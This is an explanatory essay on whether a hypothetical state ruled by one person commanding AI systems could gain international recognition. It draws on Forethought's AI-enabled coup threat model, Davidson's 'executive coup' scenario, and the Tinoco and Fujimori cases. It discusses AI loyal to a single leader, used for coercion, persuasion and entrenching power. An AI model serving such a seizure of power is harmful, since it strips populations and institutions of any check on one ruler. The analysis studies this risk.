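# International recognition and sovereignty for a state ruled by one person through AI

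## What recognition is and what depends on it

In international law, recognition is one state's acceptance that another state exists, or that a particular group or person speaks for it. Governments rely on it when they sign treaties, exchange ambassadors, claim money in foreign banks or take a seat at the United Nations. If machines can replace soldiers, a ruler could hold a country without human troops. That ruler may still need other governments, and it is not obvious that force at home can obtain what those governments provide.

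The idea of such a ruler comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought published in April 2025. Even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI could end that dependence, they argued, because one leader could fill those posts with AI systems loyal to him alone. A single person might then take and hold a country without human supporters. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force once machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him at the start.

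All of this concerns a possible future. Davidson and his co-authors wrote that the danger depends on AI far more capable than anything in use in April 2025, and most of the military routes they considered also require armies to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns more starkly of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system, but it relies on Forethought for the point. Here, an AI-run state means a hypothetical country in which one person, the solo ruler, gives the orders and AI systems do most of the fighting, policing and administration. Automated coercion means force and surveillance that machines carry out in place of human soldiers and police.

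Forethought suggested that the leaders of a coup in the country that leads the world in AI might go on to control everyone else. Recognition would then be irrelevant, because no independent governments would be left to grant it. It matters when the solo ruler holds only one country and other governments still make their own decisions.

### A state and its government

Recognition can apply to a state or to a government. Other states recognize a state when they accept that a territory and its people form one, and they recognize a government when they accept that a particular group or person speaks for a state that already exists.

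A country can recognise a state without recognising anyone as its government, as Anderson (2021) showed from American policy toward Afghanistan in *History and the Recognition of the Taliban*. The United States recognised Afghanistan as a state in 1921, but for at least the last two decades of the twentieth century it recognised nobody as Afghanistan's government. American diplomats stayed in Kabul until January 1989 under a chargé d'affaires. The host government does not have to accredit this kind of envoy, so the United States could keep an embassy there without accepting the regime.

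The usual test for a state comes from the *Convention on Rights and Duties of States*, adopted in 1933 by the Seventh International Conference of American States and known to lawyers as the Montevideo Convention. Article 1 gives four criteria: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only states of the Americas took part, but the American Society of International Law's index entry *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* describes the text as the standard definition. The criteria set no minimum size, and the political scientist Stephen Krasner, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2009, gave the example of Nauru, a recognised state with thirteen square miles of land and just over 10,000 citizens.

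A solo ruler would most likely take over a country that already passes this test. Under the Montevideo Convention, recognition of a state is irrevocable, so a coup changes neither the country's statehood nor its obligations. The new ruler would still need recognition as that state's government. Someone who used machines to form a new country from part of an existing one would need recognition for both the new state and its government. If a ruler used machines to seize a neighbour's land, Article 11 would oblige the convention's parties not to recognise the territory gained by force.

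### Control, elections and the effect of recognition

Lawyers disagree about what recognition does. Under the declaratory theory, it only acknowledges that a state or government already exists. Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention adopts this view for states, describing their political existence as "independent of recognition by the other states". The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, applied the same reasoning to governments after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. It concluded that the Taliban were probably Afghanistan's legal government, although no country had recognised them at the time of its analysis. The practical reason is that if the law treats a country as having no government when a group plainly runs it, nobody answers for the state's obligations or can assert its rights.

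The constitutive theory holds that recognition helps make an entity a state, so an entity that nobody recognises is not yet a state in law. *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025) comes close to this view when it lists an act of recognition among the features of sovereignty. Kosovo and South Ossetia, two small breakaway territories, show the theory's appeal. By early 2009, 54 countries had recognised Kosovo, but only Russia and Nicaragua had recognised South Ossetia. Krasner judged both badly governed, and in his piece for the Hoover Institution he attributed the difference in recognition to other states' interests.

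The declaratory theory is the conventional one, and it suits a solo ruler better because it ties legal standing to facts at home. For a government, the main fact is effective control, meaning lasting command of most of the territory, with the population obeying. When Britain stopped formally recognising new governments in 1980, it said it would decide how to deal with unconstitutional regimes by asking whether they could exercise such control "of themselves". It is harder to say whether obedience to machines would satisfy the test, since judges and diplomats have applied it only to governments made of people.

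Even on the declaratory view, control is not always enough. South Africa ran Namibia for years after the UN General Assembly had ended its mandate there. In 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal, and other states then had to refuse treaties with South Africa about the territory. According to the ICCT, the law imposes a similar bar on a government that comes to power through a foreign state's illegal use of force.

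A rival test, democratic legitimacy, has gained ground since the 1990s. After soldiers overthrew President Kabbah of Sierra Leone in 1997, Britain continued to recognise him as head of government although he had lost control of the country. Barber (2022), in *The Role of the General Assembly in Determining the Legitimacy of Governments*, collected such cases and argued that, where two authorities compete, practice is moving towards the elected one. Some of the scholarship she reviewed contains contrary evidence. Dozens of undemocratic states have general recognition, and by 2009 eight African regimes that had come to power in coups had addressed the General Assembly without objection from the UN or the African Union. Both sets of facts are consistent if the democratic test matters mainly when an ousted elected government still claims power. In that case, a surviving elected predecessor would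 threaten a solo ruler's recognition more than general opposition to dictatorship would.

Many changes of government happen without other states publicly addressing recognition. In 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that his country would stop issuing declarations of recognition because he said issuing them meant judging other nations' internal affairs. Most governments now have some version of his policy. They still have to decide whom to deal with, as Barber pointed out, and after a coup they often have to state their decision publicly.

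De facto recognition falls between non-recognition and de jure recognition. It means treating a regime as the government for certain basic purposes because it is in control. De jure recognition is official acceptance and brings wider privileges. If an unrecognised junta unlawfully seizes a foreign-owned mine, its acts count as the state's acts, so the state may owe compensation. The same junta may still be unable to draw on the state's account in London.

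### Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty

Much of the confusion about rulers of this kind comes from the word "sovereign", which can mean that a ruler is obeyed at home or that other states accept the ruler's country as an equal. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four meanings:

- Domestic sovereignty is the authority structure inside a state and its ability to regulate what people do.
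- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the borders: goods, money, people, ideas, disease.
- Vattelian sovereignty, after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority.
- International legal sovereignty is mutual recognition between states.

Krasner called these "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) kept its international legal sovereignty through the 1990s while its government did not effectively control the country. The Soviet Union's satellites in eastern Europe were also recognised, but Moscow interfered heavily in their domestic institutions. Taiwan, by contrast, is prosperous and well governed, but only about twenty states recognised it in 2009.

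Automated coercion would affect these four kinds of sovereignty very unevenly. Machines that watch and fight could plausibly give a solo ruler obedience at home and closed borders, and perhaps safety from foreign interference. But international legal sovereignty consists of acts by other governments, which policing at home cannot replace. For most of the twentieth century, control was usually enough to win recognition, and under Estrada's policy it often still is. Krasner's cases show, however, that a government can have control without recognition or recognition without control, and that the cause may lie outside the country.

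### What recognition can bring

The table sets out the main benefits and, for each, the people outside the country on whom it depends.

| Benefit | What it allows | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in court | Bringing claims abroad in the state's name | Foreign judges, who often follow their own government |
| Immunity | Protection from foreign courts for the state, its diplomats and its serving head | Foreign judges and prosecutors |
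| A UN seat | Speaking and voting for the state | The General Assembly, under its own rules |
| Treaties | Binding promises from other states | The other party to each treaty |
| Assets and credit | Use of reserves, embassies and other property abroad; new loans | Foreign banks and courts; lenders such as the International Monetary Fund |
| Intervention by invitation | Lawful help from foreign troops | The state that sends them |
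| Trade and investment | Buying, selling and borrowing on ordinary terms | Foreign companies and the governments that regulate them |

The ICCT argues that a government in effective control is entitled to exercise its state's rights even if no one recognises it, and that a foreign state that ignores those rights breaks the law. But it concedes that non-recognition can make those rights impossible to enforce. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund withheld money from Afghanistan after 2021, including emergency funds for the pandemic, because states had not recognised its new rulers.

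In British courts, for example, judges treat the British government's statement of whom it recognises in a foreign country as conclusive. If the government has made no such statement, they apply a test from *Somalia v Woodhouse*, a case from the early 1990s. They ask whether the claimant is the constitutional government, how firm and stable its administrative control is, and what dealings it has had with the British government. In marginal cases they also ask how widely other states recognise it. A solo ruler with complete command of the territory would do very well on control. A ruler who had taken power in a coup would probably do badly on constitutionality, and the other two factors would depend on decisions by foreign governments.

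Recognition by one friendly power cannot always make up for a lack of wider recognition. In 2014 Russia justified its military intervention in Ukraine by citing a request from the ousted president, Viktor Yanukovych, but states and scholars regarded the intervention as illegal. Barber concluded that a state may recognise whomever it likes for its own purposes, but cannot by itself settle who holds a government's rights in international law. A solo ruler with a single patron would therefore get an ambassador and perhaps a trade agreement, but the other benefits of recognition would remain in doubt.

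Recognition does not guarantee the benefits in the table either. States that recognise each other can still refuse aid, cut off trade, impose sanctions or go to war, as Anderson stressed. Trade depends least on recognition. Taiwan trades extensively with countries that do not recognise it, while North Korea is recognised but has little contact with much of the world.

### Force, work and consent

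Three questions about an AI-run state are easily confused: whether force can produce these benefits, whether AI can do the work of obtaining them, and whether other states will consent. For example, a solo ruler might want a treaty to use a port in a neighbouring country. Automated coercion can secure the roads on the ruler's own side of the border, which gives the neighbour some reason to believe that goods will arrive. AI systems could draft the text, study the neighbour's interests and prepare every round of talks. But there is no treaty until the neighbour agrees to one. Before signing, its officials will want to see full powers, the document authorising a person to negotiate or sign for a state. The delegates at Montevideo had to show theirs in 1933 before they could agree on the definition of a state. The neighbour's officials will also have to decide whether the person who issued the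 document governs the country.

A ruler could also use force against neighbouring states. Krasner counted coercion and imposition among the enduring patterns of international politics, and a ruler with a large machine army might frighten a weak government into recognition. This would differ from holding down a population at home because the targets would have their own armies and allies. The ruler would also have to repeat the threat in many capitals, since non-recognition hurts most when a major power or a large share of the world's states persists in it.

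AI might also help win other governments' consent through persuasion, which Forethought listed among the abilities that could help someone seize power. It is uncertain how much persuasion would achieve between governments. Russia's refusal to recognize Kosovo was not due to a lack of good arguments for recognition, and several of the states that refused, including Spain and Sri Lanka, had possible breakaway regions of their own to consider. A better diplomat, human or AI, could offer such a government a better deal, but the deal would have to include something the government wanted more than it feared the precedent.

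## Costa Rica in 1917 and Peru in 1992: how a ruler takes power changes the question

Federico Tinoco of Costa Rica and Alberto Fujimori of Peru both used soldiers to violate their countries' constitutions. Tinoco was only secretary of war when he seized power, so foreign governments had to decide whether to accept him as Costa Rica's ruler, and several of the most powerful refused. Fujimori was already president, and although foreign governments cut aid to Peru and a few broke off contact, they continued to treat him as the country's representative.

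### Wilson's refusal

In January 1917 Tinoco accused President Alfredo González of seeking an unconstitutional re-election and used the army and navy to take over the government. González took refuge in the American legation and then escaped to the United States. Tinoco held elections, won about 61,000 votes to his opponent's 259, and brought in a new constitution that June. For the next two years nobody inside Costa Rica seriously challenged him.

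On the usual view of the time, effective control like this was enough for recognition, but President Woodrow Wilson's administration wanted more. On 9 February 1917 it announced that it would recognise no new government in Costa Rica without clear proof of election "by legal and constitutional means". Two weeks later it told American citizens to expect no diplomatic help with claims arising from loans to Tinoco's circle or business with it. In April 1918, after hearing that Tinoco's agents were promising a change in American policy, the State Department said that the policy would not change. All three notes appear in the United Nations' text of the 1923 arbitration award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*, which also describes Tinoco's rule in detail.

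Twenty governments recognised Tinoco, including those of Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Spain and Germany. Britain, France and Italy did not, probably because the United States, their ally in the First World War, had refused first. Costa Rica declared war on Germany under Tinoco, but the Allies did not let it sign the peace treaty at Versailles.

American policy helped Tinoco in one respect. Washington discouraged González and his friends from attacking Costa Rica, because it thought fighting in Central America would harm the Allied cause. But by early 1919 Tinoco was ruling under martial law, and that summer he authorised 15 million colones in new banknotes because his credit was sinking and his army was expensive. He resigned in August and left for Europe. It is hard to tell how much Wilson contributed to his fall. The American warning to lenders probably hurt Tinoco's credit, but the arbitrator,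 William Howard Taft, said only that non-recognition "may have aided" Tinoco's successors.

### What Taft thought non-recognition proved

Costa Rica's restored government wanted to escape Tinoco's debts. In August 1920 its Congress passed Law 41, the Law of Nullities, over the president's veto. The law cancelled every contract the executive had made with private parties between 27 January 1917 and 2 September 1919, along with the new banknotes. Two British-owned companies had claims against Costa Rica as a result. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in the cancelled notes, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company had a concession to look for oil in half the country. Britain took up both claims, although it had never recognised Tinoco, and the two governments asked Taft, a former US president who was by then chief justice, to decide.

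Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never led a government under international law, because he had violated the constitution of 1871 and leading powers had refused to recognise him. Taft rejected both points. He reasoned that if a government had to conform to the constitution it had overthrown, no revolution could ever produce one. He asked whether everyone within Tinoco's reach accepted his control, whether any rival force claimed to govern, and whether his administration did the ordinary work of a government. The courts had sat, the legislature had passed laws, and there had been no substantial resistance until a few months before his government fell. Taft concluded that Tinoco had led "an actual sovereign government".

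Taft wrote that when foreign governments refuse to recognise a regime, the refusal is usually good evidence that the regime lacks independence or control, because that is what they have usually looked into. Wilson had instead looked into how Tinoco came to power, so his refusal revealed little about who ran Costa Rica. Taft thought the same was probably true, to some degree, of the European allies' refusals. Wilson's test was also not a rule of international law, because not all nations had accepted it. A 1907 treaty did not help Costa Rica either. In it, the Central American republics had promised not to recognise any government born of a coup until free elections had restored constitutional order. Britain had not signed it, and by Taft's account every signatory except Nicaragua had recognised Tinoco after his election anyway.

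Costa Rica argued that Britain could not refuse to recognise Tinoco and then sue on his contracts. Lawyers call such a bar estoppel, and it protects people who would suffer because they relied on someone's earlier conduct. Taft, the arbitrator, could not see that the new government had changed its position in reliance on Britain's refusal. As an international arbitrator, he was also free to look at the facts, whereas a British judge would have had to follow the British government's view.

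A solo ruler in firm control could still bind the country even if other states withheld recognition because of a coup, and a later government could not cancel all of the ruler's acts by statute. This would mostly benefit the ruler's creditors. Tinoco himself gained nothing from the award, which came four years after his fall and only because his successors agreed to arbitrate. Lenders in 1919 could not have counted on that.

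### The Royal Bank's million colones

Taft had decided that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica, but he still had to decide whether it had done so in these two transactions. The Royal Bank's claim began on 16 July 1919, about a month before Tinoco left, when the treasury minister deposited a cheque for 1,000,000 colones in the government's account there. The cheque was drawn on the Banco Internacional, a Costa Rican bank under government supervision, which paid it with a thousand notes of 1,000 colones each. These notes were unissued bonds that the government had decided to treat as money until it could print proper notes. The Royal Bank agreed to keep them out of circulation, and the minister promised to pay 10 per cent interest on whatever he spent and to replace them with ordinary notes by 15 September.

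In the account Britain submitted, about twenty cheques used up the deposit for government purposes. Taft reached a different conclusion from the dates and amounts in the treasury's own books, which Costa Rica produced. On 17 July, 900,000 of the colones were converted into a credit of $200,000 in a separate gold account, at 4.5 colones to the dollar. The remaining 100,000 went to Enrique Clare, apparently as part of the cost of the exchange. On 2 August the minister drew two cheques on the gold account for $100,000 each. The first covered Federico Tinoco's expenses as head of state on his "approaching trip abroad". The second paid four years of salary and legation expenses in advance to his brother José Joaquín, whom Federico had named minister to Italy. José Joaquín died eight days later during street disturbances in the capital.

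The bank had put two of the odd notes into circulation at face value, which left it with 998 and a claim for 998,000 colones. Taft held that the form of the transaction was not enough and that the bank had to show it had supplied money to the government "for its legitimate use", which it could not do. One of the bank's own agents testified that people knew for certain in July that the Tinocos were about to go. The bank therefore knew that Federico's $100,000 would support him in exile, and must have known that his brother would not serve four years in Rome for a government about to collapse. The bank had also seen the treasury's books before the arbitration began, and had offered no explanation of them.

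Costa Rica had sued José Joaquín's estate for his $100,000, and in December 1922 his widow settled by giving the state a mortgage for the full sum. Costa Rica could not fairly keep the mortgage while refusing to repay the bank for that money, so Taft ordered it to transfer the mortgage to the bank and ordered the bank to hand back its 998 notes. The bank received nothing for Federico's $100,000.

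The oil company also lost, because its concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution of 1917, regardless of the Law of Nullities. The concession limited the taxes the company would pay for fifty years. Only the full Congress could grant such a limit, and only the Chamber of Deputies had approved this one. Tinoco had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company on the same ground.

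Both rulings relied on a distinction between Tinoco and the Costa Rican state, which was clear because Tinoco had left much of the government in place. His successors could inspect the treasury's books, and his own constitution defined the legislature's powers. In an AI-run state, the same person might write the law, keep the books and approve every payment. An oil company would have less reason to worry about a missing legislative vote, since the ruler could make any concession valid by decree. A bank would face much more risk, because it would need to show that its money served the country, and most of the evidence would come from systems the ruler controlled.

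Some spending would be hard to classify as public or private even with honest accounts. Cash for a ruler's exile is plainly private, but a fleet of police drones is a public purchase whose main effect may be to keep one person in office. Taft's award gives no rule for such purchases. Automated coercion at home would not reassure a careful lender, who might ask for collateral abroad, pay suppliers directly, or refuse to lend.

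### Peru's president closes Congress

Fujimori had won Peru's presidency in 1990 but had no majority in either house of Congress. On 5 April 1992, with the military's support, he dissolved Congress and suspended the parts of the constitution that conflicted with his aims. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, in its *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993), described soldiers with tanks occupying the Palace of Justice and the leaders of both chambers under house arrest. By the end of the month Fujimori had dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges, the eight members of the constitutional court, and 130 other people, many of them judges and prosecutors. In his emergency law, he also assured foreign readers that Peru would respect its existing treaties, contracts and other international commitments.

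Foreign governments reacted quickly, mostly by withholding money. The United States froze $300 million in economic aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru Vice President Rallies Critics of Coup* (1992). Germany and Spain also suspended aid, and most international lenders delayed planned loans. Venezuela broke off diplomatic relations, as Country Studies' *Foreign Relations Under Fujimori* records, and Argentina withdrew its ambassador. In the Rio Group's *Comunicado sobre la situación en Perú* (1992), twelve Latin American and Caribbean foreign ministers barred Peru from the regional forum's meetings until it restored constitutional government. They did not offer Peru's place to Fujimori's opponents.

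Fernando Belaúnde, a former president, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Fujimori had "stopped being constitutional president by his own decision". A majority of the dissolved Congress, meeting in private homes, declared the presidency vacant and elected the second vice-president, Carlos García, in Fujimori's place. Its members then prepared to swear in the first vice-president, San Román, as Peru's legitimate president. Fujimori therefore faced a rival with a constitutional argument and the support of an elected legislature. Ousted governments elsewhere have sometimes kept their recognition in this situation.

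The coup did not visibly change whom other states treated as Peru's government. The day after it, the White House deplored what "President Fujimori" had done and said it was reviewing its aid (*Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Smith on the Peruvian Government Crisis*, 1992). On 13 April the Organization of American States (OAS) voted 32 to 0, with Peru abstaining, to deplore the seizure of power, but it imposed no economic sanctions (Los Angeles Times, *OAS Denounces Fujimori's Power Grab*, 1992). Fujimori's foreign minister spoke for Peru at the meeting. The mediators the OAS sent to Lima also met the opposition, but Fujimori was the one they pressed to restore democracy. Even Venezuela, which broke off relations, did not necessarily withdraw recognition, since a state can close an embassy and still accept the same government as the country's own.

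### What Fujimori conceded

Foreign pressure changed Fujimori's plans. He had first proposed that his own cabinet draft constitutional reforms and put them to a plebiscite in November 1992. At an OAS meeting in the Bahamas on 18 May, he promised instead that an elected congress would rewrite the constitution. The American delegate, Lawrence Eagleburger, called the speech "clearly movement forward", while a delegate from Grenada said that "this man hates democracy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OAS Reserved as Fujimori Vows Reforms* (1992).

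Fujimori then scaled back his promise. On 2 June he said that Peruvians would elect an 80-member assembly on 18 October and a regular congress the following year. On 25 June he moved the assembly vote to 22 November and postponed the regular congress until his term ended in 1995. *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994), published by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, counts this as his fourth change to the timetable. The November election took place, but Fujimori never had to give up the presidency or restore the Congress he had closed.

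Washington accepted this and slightly relaxed its freeze on aid once an election was scheduled. The political scientist McClintock found that between 1993 and 1998 Peru received more American aid than any other country in Latin America or the Caribbean. The Bush administration had been reluctant to put pressure on Peru from the start. It feared that sanctions would help the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, and disrupt operations against the drug trade in a country that grew about 60 per cent of the world's coca leaf. These interests explain why the penalties were light, but they do not fully explain why recognition was not at issue, because governments that did impose penalties chose ones other than withholding recognition.

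The route to power explains this better. When an outsider takes over, foreign governments must immediately decide whose ambassador to receive and whose signature to honour. When a president closes Congress, the ambassadors are already in place and the same person still signs for the state. To withdraw recognition, a foreign government has to act deliberately, find someone else to recognise, and accept that the ruler it has rejected still controls the ports, the police and the safety of the foreign government's own embassy. Cutting aid is easier, and a government can reverse it in a week.

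Peru's 1930 coup contrasts with the events of 1992. In August 1930 Lieutenant Colonel Luis Sánchez Cerro overthrew President Augusto Leguía, and the United States refused to recognise his junta, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Peru (1912-present)*. The comparison is only suggestive, because diplomacy changed over the intervening 62 years, but it is consistent with the idea that how a ruler takes power affects recognition.

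### What the data on self-coups can show

Political scientists call what Fujimori did a self-coup. Goldsmith (2024) compiled the fullest list, drawing on eight earlier datasets and original research, and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. The list includes only sudden, illegal power grabs that directly involved the sitting leader. The earlier datasets differed widely in which events they included.

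Goldsmith's statistical analysis, which he presented as an illustration, found that countries that received more international economic aid after a self-coup were less likely to hold competitive elections. Peru in 1992 fits this pattern, because donors withheld money and Fujimori scheduled a vote. The pattern does not prove that aid is the cause, since donors may give most to the rulers they need most, and those rulers may have the least reason to hold elections. Goldsmith's data cover who carried out each self-coup, against whom, when and how, but not how often foreign governments withdrew recognition. Without that count, the claim that incumbents usually keep recognition rests on individual cases and on the logic of diplomatic practice.

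The evidence on why self-coups fail at home is better. Goetze and co-authors compared the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, which they classed as an attempted self-coup, with attempts by other leaders. They found that military backing for the leader distinguished the successful attempts from the failed ones. Fujimori had that backing, but an incumbent who could automate coercion might not need it.

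### The executive route to an AI-run state

This is why incumbents matter so much to the AI scenario. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, described what he calls an executive coup, in which a head of state who "already has legitimacy" removes the checks on his power one by one. Davidson said that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against executive coups. AI could free an incumbent from dependence on human supporters. It could also give him an advantage in every political struggle if he controlled the most powerful systems and denied them to opponents. Davidson added that it might be entirely legal under current American law to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief.

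He thought already autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, were at very high risk. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by any route, including one led by an AI company, at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". Others who write about AI risk go further and think a sitting leader is the most likely person to end up in sole control, because the security services already answer to the leader and anyone else would have to build power from nothing.

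In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that an American president could, without a coup, use AI to enforce every law against everyone, saturate public debate with government messages, and put a proxy for his own preferences into decisions across the bureaucracy. He thought all of this was consistent with existing constitutional doctrine and possible with the technology of 2025 or the next few years. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* starts from the same expectation, that AI will strengthen the executive against the other branches unless policy prevents it. The trends it lists closely match Rozenshtein's, so it adds little independent support.

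Fujimori's takeover gave other governments a date to respond to. Tanks surrounded the courts on 5 April, and foreign ministers met in Washington eight days later. If a president gathered the same power over several years, through lawful emergency orders and software contracts, there might be no such day. Goldsmith's definition excludes these slow takeovers because they are not sudden, and foreign ministries would struggle to say when one had happened. By the time machines did most of the policing, other governments would have been receiving the ruler's ambassadors for years.

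### When states have refused an incumbent

Incumbents do sometimes lose recognition. After Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, President Laurent Gbagbo stayed in office and kept much of the army, but the United Nations certified that his opponent, Alassane Ouattara, had won, and the General Assembly accepted Ouattara's ambassador. Other governments also refused to recognize the Gambia's president after he lost an election in 2016. In 2019, after a disputed re-election in Venezuela, dozens of governments stopped recognizing the president and recognized the head of the legislature instead. In each case the incumbent's mandate had run out, or other states said it had, and someone else had a claim to succeed him.

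Fujimori's position in 1992 was different because he had three years left in his term. His opponents could argue that he had forfeited the presidency, but not that he had lost an election.

A bad election is often not enough to end a ruler's recognition, however. Fujimori claimed a third term in 2000 after a vote that international observers judged neither free nor fair, and McClintock describes a second tense clash with Washington in which the American government again held back. In 2020 the European Union rejected the official result of Alexander Lukashenko's re-election in Belarus, yet his government kept the country's seat at the United Nations. To gain recognition, a rival seems to need an election result that outsiders will certify, or at least an office that gives them a legal reason to switch. Even such an office is no guarantee, since San Román had one in 1992 and it did not help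 him.

For a solo ruler who began as an elected president, recognition would be most at risk when the term ended. Surveillance and propaganda could make an election defeat that could be certified much less likely, by preventing a serious opponent from emerging or by leaving nobody able to count the votes independently. Other governments would also have no expiry date to cite if the ruler had already lawfully abolished the term limit, or if the country had no competitive elections in the first place.

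## Whether one person commanding machines would count as a government

No court or foreign ministry has yet had to decide whether one person commanding machines is a government, but lawyers broadly agree on the tests that would apply. In the ICCT's summary, a government controls the state's territory effectively, independently and durably, the population recognises its authority, and no rival authority is effective. Applying these tests to machines is inference. A solo ruler in firm control would probably pass, but there is room for doubt about what obedience proves when machines enforce it, and about whether the ruler or the machines' supplier is in charge.

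### Whether a government needs officials

International law sets no minimum number of officials. The closest authority is *Western Sahara (Advisory Opinion)* (1975), in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered who had legal ties to the territory when Spain colonised it in the 1880s. Morocco asked the judges to allow for the unusual structure of its old sultanate, which rested less on fixed territory than on the allegiance of tribes to the Sultan through local leaders called caids. The Court agreed, saying that no rule "requires the structure of a State to follow any particular pattern", but added that a state's structure could help to show whether a display of authority was real.

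The judges then looked for things the Sultan's government had done in Western Sahara, such as appointing caids, collecting taxes and sending expeditions. Nearly all the appointments concerned places inside present-day Morocco, the expeditions of 1882 and 1886 had stopped short of the territory, and there was no convincing evidence of taxation. Morocco had shown ties of allegiance with some nomadic tribes but not sovereignty over the land. By the same approach, a solo ruler whose machines collect taxes and patrol roads could point to many such acts. This is an inference, since the case was about territory and the judges did not consider who counts as a government.

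*Micronations*, a legal survey of self-declared countries, quotes the jurist James Crawford as writing that a state needs a "government or system of government" that generally controls its territory and does not share that control with outsiders. "System of government" is broad enough to cover one person using a large amount of software. The survey also found no rule prescribing how effective a government must be, and Somalia remained a state when its government barely functioned. A country would likewise remain a state if its AI-run administration broke down, but this would not help the ruler's claim to be its government.

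Very small governments have failed for reasons other than their size. Leonard Casley's Hutt River Province, surrounded by Western Australia, had fewer than 20 permanent residents and no army when he declared war on Australia by telegram in December 1977. He called the war off by telegram two days later, and the Australian government answered neither message. According to *Micronations*, such ventures usually fail the test of statehood because they cannot exclude the authority of the country around them. A solo ruler with machine police would have the means to exclude that authority.

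In 1978 the administrative court in Cologne considered a similar venture, Sealand, a former British military platform of 1,300 square metres on concrete pillars off the English coast. Quimbee's *In re Duchy of Sealand* puts its population at 106, with 30 to 40 of them permanent residents. A man who had been a German citizen obtained a Sealand citizenship document and asked the court to declare that he was no longer German. The court refused to treat Sealand as a state. *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1978* (1980), a review of that year's German rulings, gives its reasons. A state needs territory, a people and a public authority over them. Territory must be a naturally formed part of the earth's surface, which a platform is not, and a small group counts as a people only if its members share an essentially permanent communal life.

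Neither reason concerned the size of Sealand's administration, but the second could matter to a solo ruler. Someone who drove out the inhabitants and ran the mines and factories with robots would have territory and authority but perhaps no people, and nothing in the ruling suggests that machines could count as part of a people. An AI-run state would need a human population for legal purposes even if its ruler did not otherwise need one.

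### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister who would clean up public procurement. Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's information-society agency had first built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

Diella's legal status is lower than the title "virtual minister" suggests. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to join the cabinet. A human politician therefore kept the powers and remained accountable for their use.

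By September 2026, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) had already called the project a smokescreen for embezzlement, though this is a critic's charge, not a court's finding. Hasanaliaj's *Albania's AI Turn* (2026), about the country's wider use of AI, asked who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. Rama continued to defend Diella, telling the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that it was meant to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

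Diella is weak evidence about an AI-run state, because a full human government surrounds it and other countries had no reason to reconsider whom they were dealing with. But the decree suggests that a solo ruler might avoid the question of whether a machine can hold office by holding every ministry personally and treating the AI systems as equipment. Many rulers have held several ministries at once, and no rule of international law limits the number.

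### What obedience proves

Effective control has never required popularity. The population must recognise the government's authority but, in the ICCT's words, "not necessarily" support it. Foreign governments could once infer at least some acquiescence from a regime's survival, because a dictator with a human staff depends on people who can refuse. If the regime lasted, enough of them had gone along with it, for whatever reason. Taft reasoned similarly in the Tinoco case when he gave weight to the lack of resistance in Costa Rica.

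Automated coercion makes a regime's survival weaker evidence that people accept its rule. Machines do not desert when ordered to fire on a crowd, so survival no longer shows that the regime's own forces accept it. If strikes do no damage and surveillance exposes conspiracies early, the public may be quiet only because resistance is hopeless. The regime could then last ten years because its equipment works well, whether or not the public accepts it.

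This argument is an inference from the reasons behind the test, and no court has adopted it. Contributors to the legal-analysis site Just Security made a similar argument in August 2021, days after the Taliban took Kabul. They wrote that acquiescence "at the end of the barrel of a gun" should not count as a measure of popular support. But they were discussing democratic legitimacy, and they had little doubt that the Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan or that this control carried great legal weight.

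States have long recognised governments that rule by fear, and settled law supports this practice. Hayyar, in *Does a Doorkeeper Stand Before the Law?*, describes the rule as effective control of the territory with a reasonable prospect of permanency, whether or not the regime is constitutional, and adds that states have not consistently required respect for human rights as well. Foreign ministries also have no agreed way to tell a resigned population from a terrified one, and trying to do so would put the recognition of many existing governments in doubt.

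The reply is weaker if automation removes obedience as well as consent. In *Western Sahara*, the ICJ said that allegiance to a ruler indicates sovereignty only if it is real and appears in acts that show acceptance of his political authority. A farmer who pays tax out of fear has performed such an act. If software takes the money from his account and a locked gate keeps him out of the capital, he has not obeyed anyone. The AI-run state could have control without much acceptance, the reverse of Morocco's claim that tribes accepted the Sultan's spiritual authority even though they paid him no tax.

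A lawyer for the ruler could answer the acquiescence argument by pointing out that people would still register births, use the currency and apply for permits. Few regimes could automate daily life so completely that nobody had to comply with anything, so judges who wanted evidence of obedience would probably find it. Under present law, the argument is unlikely to disqualify a solo ruler, but it might be more useful to governments that wanted to refuse recognition for political reasons.

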